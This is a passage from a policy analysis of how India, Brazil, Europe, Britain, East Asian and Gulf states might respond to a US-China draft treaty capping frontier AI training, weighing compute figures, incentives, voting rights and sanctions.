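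India has signed another American-led declaration, on protecting AI supply chains, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

India also works with China through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. At their summit in New Delhi in September, BRICS leaders said that AI offered "immense opportunities" for growth (Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). MK (2026), an Indian commentator, complained in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that the leaders had recognised AI's risks but offered no restraint on frontier development. MK wants India to propose a temporary slowdown with outside inspectors, paired with wider access to computing power. This proposal isn't government policy, but it is closer than the 2025 draft to something India might accept.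 India would probably refuse the draft as it stands, but might consider a version that gave it a seat on the council and a large supply of chips.

Brazil is more openly in favour of international rules. At the UN in September, Presidents Lula and Trump took opposite positions on regulating AI (Pizarro, 2026, *Lula x Trump*). Lula had also been reluctant to endorse the New Delhi declaration because it didn't mention multilateralism or the UN, according to James Görgen's opinion piece in CircleID's *AI*, though Brazil signed at the last minute. Its complaint was about where governments make the rules, so a vote on them would probably do more to win it over than cheap access to a model.

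### Europe, Britain and East Asia

The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. But developers may still train such models, and the threshold is ten times the draft's limit.

The EU is also trying to build more capacity. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres), with up to €10 billion of public money, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Under the 2025 draft, these centres could run existing models and train small ones with permission, but they couldn't do the large training runs they are partly meant for.

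France would probably be the hardest EU member to persuade. It is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, and it opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica before the EU joined in June 2026. However, France was objecting to an American-led group rather than to limits on AI. The EU's entry shows that France can give way, but Pax Silica isn't binding, and joining it was a much smaller sacrifice for France than accepting a training cap would be.

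Britain's government comes closest to sharing the worry behind the treaty. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)):

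- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would cap training. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute without asking for restraint in return.

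Burnham had already presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the support of the United States and China. If both agreed on a limit, Britain would find it hard to explain a refusal. In a January 2025 YouGov survey for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, though people answering a poll don't have to consider what they would give up under a ban.

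Japan and South Korea would give up existing programmes. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing large models for robots and factories and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if these chips were no faster than H100s, the cluster could reach the draft's limit in about a day. South Korea produced eight of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Both countries rely on American chips and military protection, so they would be under heavy pressure to sign. An exemption for industrial models would probably matter more to Japan than access to an American chatbot.

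### States with chips, energy or capital

Countries that make chips and chip-making equipment would lose future sales under the draft, because it bans the design of better AI chips. They are rich enough to buy most of the AI they want, so access to models would be a poor incentive. Compensation for lost business or a seat on the council would appeal to them more.

The Gulf states have shown what they want mostly by buying chips and planning data centres. The United Arab Emirates gave up Chinese suppliers to get American chips, but it kept its freedom to train large models. A treaty would require it to give up that freedom.

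The Gulf states' bargaining position depends heavily on energy. Energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests it may give middle powers their greatest leverage. A halt would weaken that leverage by ending the largest training runs and freeing electricity for other uses, so the Gulf states could get better terms by bargaining before a halt than after one.

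Gulf funds have also invested in American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A halt would reduce the value of those shares whether or not the Gulf states joined, so they have a reason to lobby against the treaty, but staying out of it would not prevent the loss.

### Competing advice to middle powers

Analysts disagree about how middle powers should respond to American and Chinese dominance, and the strategy a government chooses would affect whether it accepts a treaty.

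Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Dean Ball think middle powers should stop trying to win the race to build frontier AI. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), they argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their economies and governments. In the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they ask what contracts, technology and institutions could guarantee lasting access to imported models. A government that took this advice would lose little by accepting a training cap and might welcome a treaty that made access more secure.

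A government whose plan depends on importing better models would still dislike a halt. But once the United States and China had stopped, refusing to sign wouldn't get it those models, so it might oppose the treaty during negotiations and then join it.

Brookings recommends that middle powers preserve a choice of suppliers. They would keep using American technology, use Chinese open-weight models where safe, and build their own systems for hospitals, power grids and other places where control matters more than price. The draft might allow many of these specialised systems. But Brookings also suggests that middle powers could share the cost of major training runs, which the draft would forbid.

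A government following this advice would be wary of a treaty that made its two main suppliers act together. It would probably ask for a reserve of chips and models outside the US and China, along with exemptions for industrial AI. Washington may also object to hedging. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell partners they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters couldn't determine whether the department would send it.

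The most ambitious advice is to build frontier models together, which Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) think a partnership of middle powers could do by pooling chips, researchers and data (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*). In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. (These figures come from a database that covers only some of the world's AI clusters.) If pooled, 79,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit in about nine hours and 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Middle powers are therefore far behind the leaders but already have more than enough computing power to break the treaty.

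The blueprint is optimistic about talent, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries long ago for California, many of whom might not want to return.

The costs are harder to estimate. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and one leading cluster $20.6 billion. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that competing at the frontier would cost around $500 billion over four years. Leicht's figure is much larger because it covers a whole programme, with about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The blueprint also included a forecast of five European gigafactories by 2027, but the Commission didn't invite bids until the middle of 2026.

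Leicht thinks a group of rich democracies could afford the project but probably won't build it. Finance ministries would see no clear way to get the money back, and the United States could withhold chips, coding tools or intelligence cooperation.

If the project went ahead, it would conflict directly with the treaty. To join, its members would have to give up an expensive shared programme that they had the means to continue. Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier models to be "valuable cards" in later negotiations, so some governments might support the project partly to get better terms from Washington and Beijing. The treaty's founders would do better to approach these countries before the money was spent.

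### Would a treaty freeze the leaders' advantage?

Some critics would see an access-for-restraint bargain as a way for the US and China to get other countries to accept their lead. MK warns that a pause must not become "a device for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead". Singh and colleagues also want AI rules that don't entrench the existing concentration of technology. In one session at the New Delhi summit, ministers and experts discussed how developing countries could avoid remaining "rule-takers" (NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*).

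Critics could object to much in the 2025 draft. Its two founders have most of the world's AI chips and would decide what everyone else could do with theirs.

Supporters can reply that if superintelligence could kill everyone, a Kenyan gains as much from preventing that as an American does. But the complaint is about who holds power and who profits, and an agreement can divide power and profits unfairly even if it makes everyone safer. The reply also won't persuade governments that doubt the danger.

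A better answer is that the leaders would stop too. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft would apply the same limit to everyone, and other countries could eventually train models up to that limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

However, the founders would keep the larger models they had trained before the treaty, and nobody else could legally match them while the halt lasted, possibly for decades. They would also keep their chips, about 17 times as many as the other G7 countries combined, on 2025 figures. The halt would stop their lead from growing but preserve much of it. The founders could answer the complaint about models by guaranteeing members access to the old ones on the same terms as their own citizens.

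Giving other members votes would address the complaint about power more directly. The founders could let a majority of the other members decide how to distribute benefits and whether to punish a violation. They would be more cautious about putting the training limit to a vote, since members that doubted the danger might raise it. One compromise would be to require both founders and a majority of the other members to approve any increase, so that neither group could end the halt on its own.

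An expiry date would give members a chance to renegotiate, but if the treaty simply ended, the United States and China could restart with over a million chips while most countries had very few. The treaty might also expire before anyone knew how to make superintelligence safe. MK's suggestion of a fixed review date is safer, provided the training limit stays in force during the review. Members could use the review to renegotiate the benefits and voting rules, and to check whether the founders had kept their promises.

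More money would compensate countries for their losses, but it would not answer the complaint, because the United States and China would still be in control. Some countries would find the offer insulting.

### Sanctions instead of payment

The plan from Scher and colleagues includes economic sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports, but relying on penalties alone would be difficult. The near-frontier state in the earlier example loses 40 units by accepting restraint. It gains 2 units of extra security and, after allowing for its doubts, values the offer at 27, so it would join if the penalty for refusing was at least 11. Without the offer, the penalty would have to be at least 38.

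Sanctions have a discouraging record. In a well-known study, Gary Hufbauer and others judged about a third of past cases at least partly successful, and the political scientist Robert Pape argued that most of those successes had other causes. But few of those cases involved anything like joint American and Chinese pressure. The two countries make up around two-fifths of the world economy, and a country under sanctions from one of them can often turn to the other. Russia, for example, has relied heavily on trade with China since Western countries imposed sweeping sanctions in 2022, and would have much more trouble if China joined them.

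The UN Security Council could in principle oblige every country to impose sanctions. But Britain, France and Russia can each veto its decisions, so it couldn't punish any of them for refusing to join. The US and China would have to impose sanctions on their own, and the EU could retaliate by restricting the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. Sanctions would also strengthen the complaint that the two countries were forcing their terms on everyone else.

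The founders could more easily stop a holdout from building frontier AI than make it sign. If Leicht is right that the United States alone could obstruct an allied frontier project, the United States and China together could obstruct almost any country's. Scher and colleagues would accept this outcome, since they want other developers either inside the treaty or too constrained to be a threat. But a country outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors, so the founders would have to find its hidden chips through spying and satellite images. As training gets cheaper, they would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Because members consent to inspections, it could be worth offering a country benefits to join even when the founders are strong enough to restrain it without its agreement.
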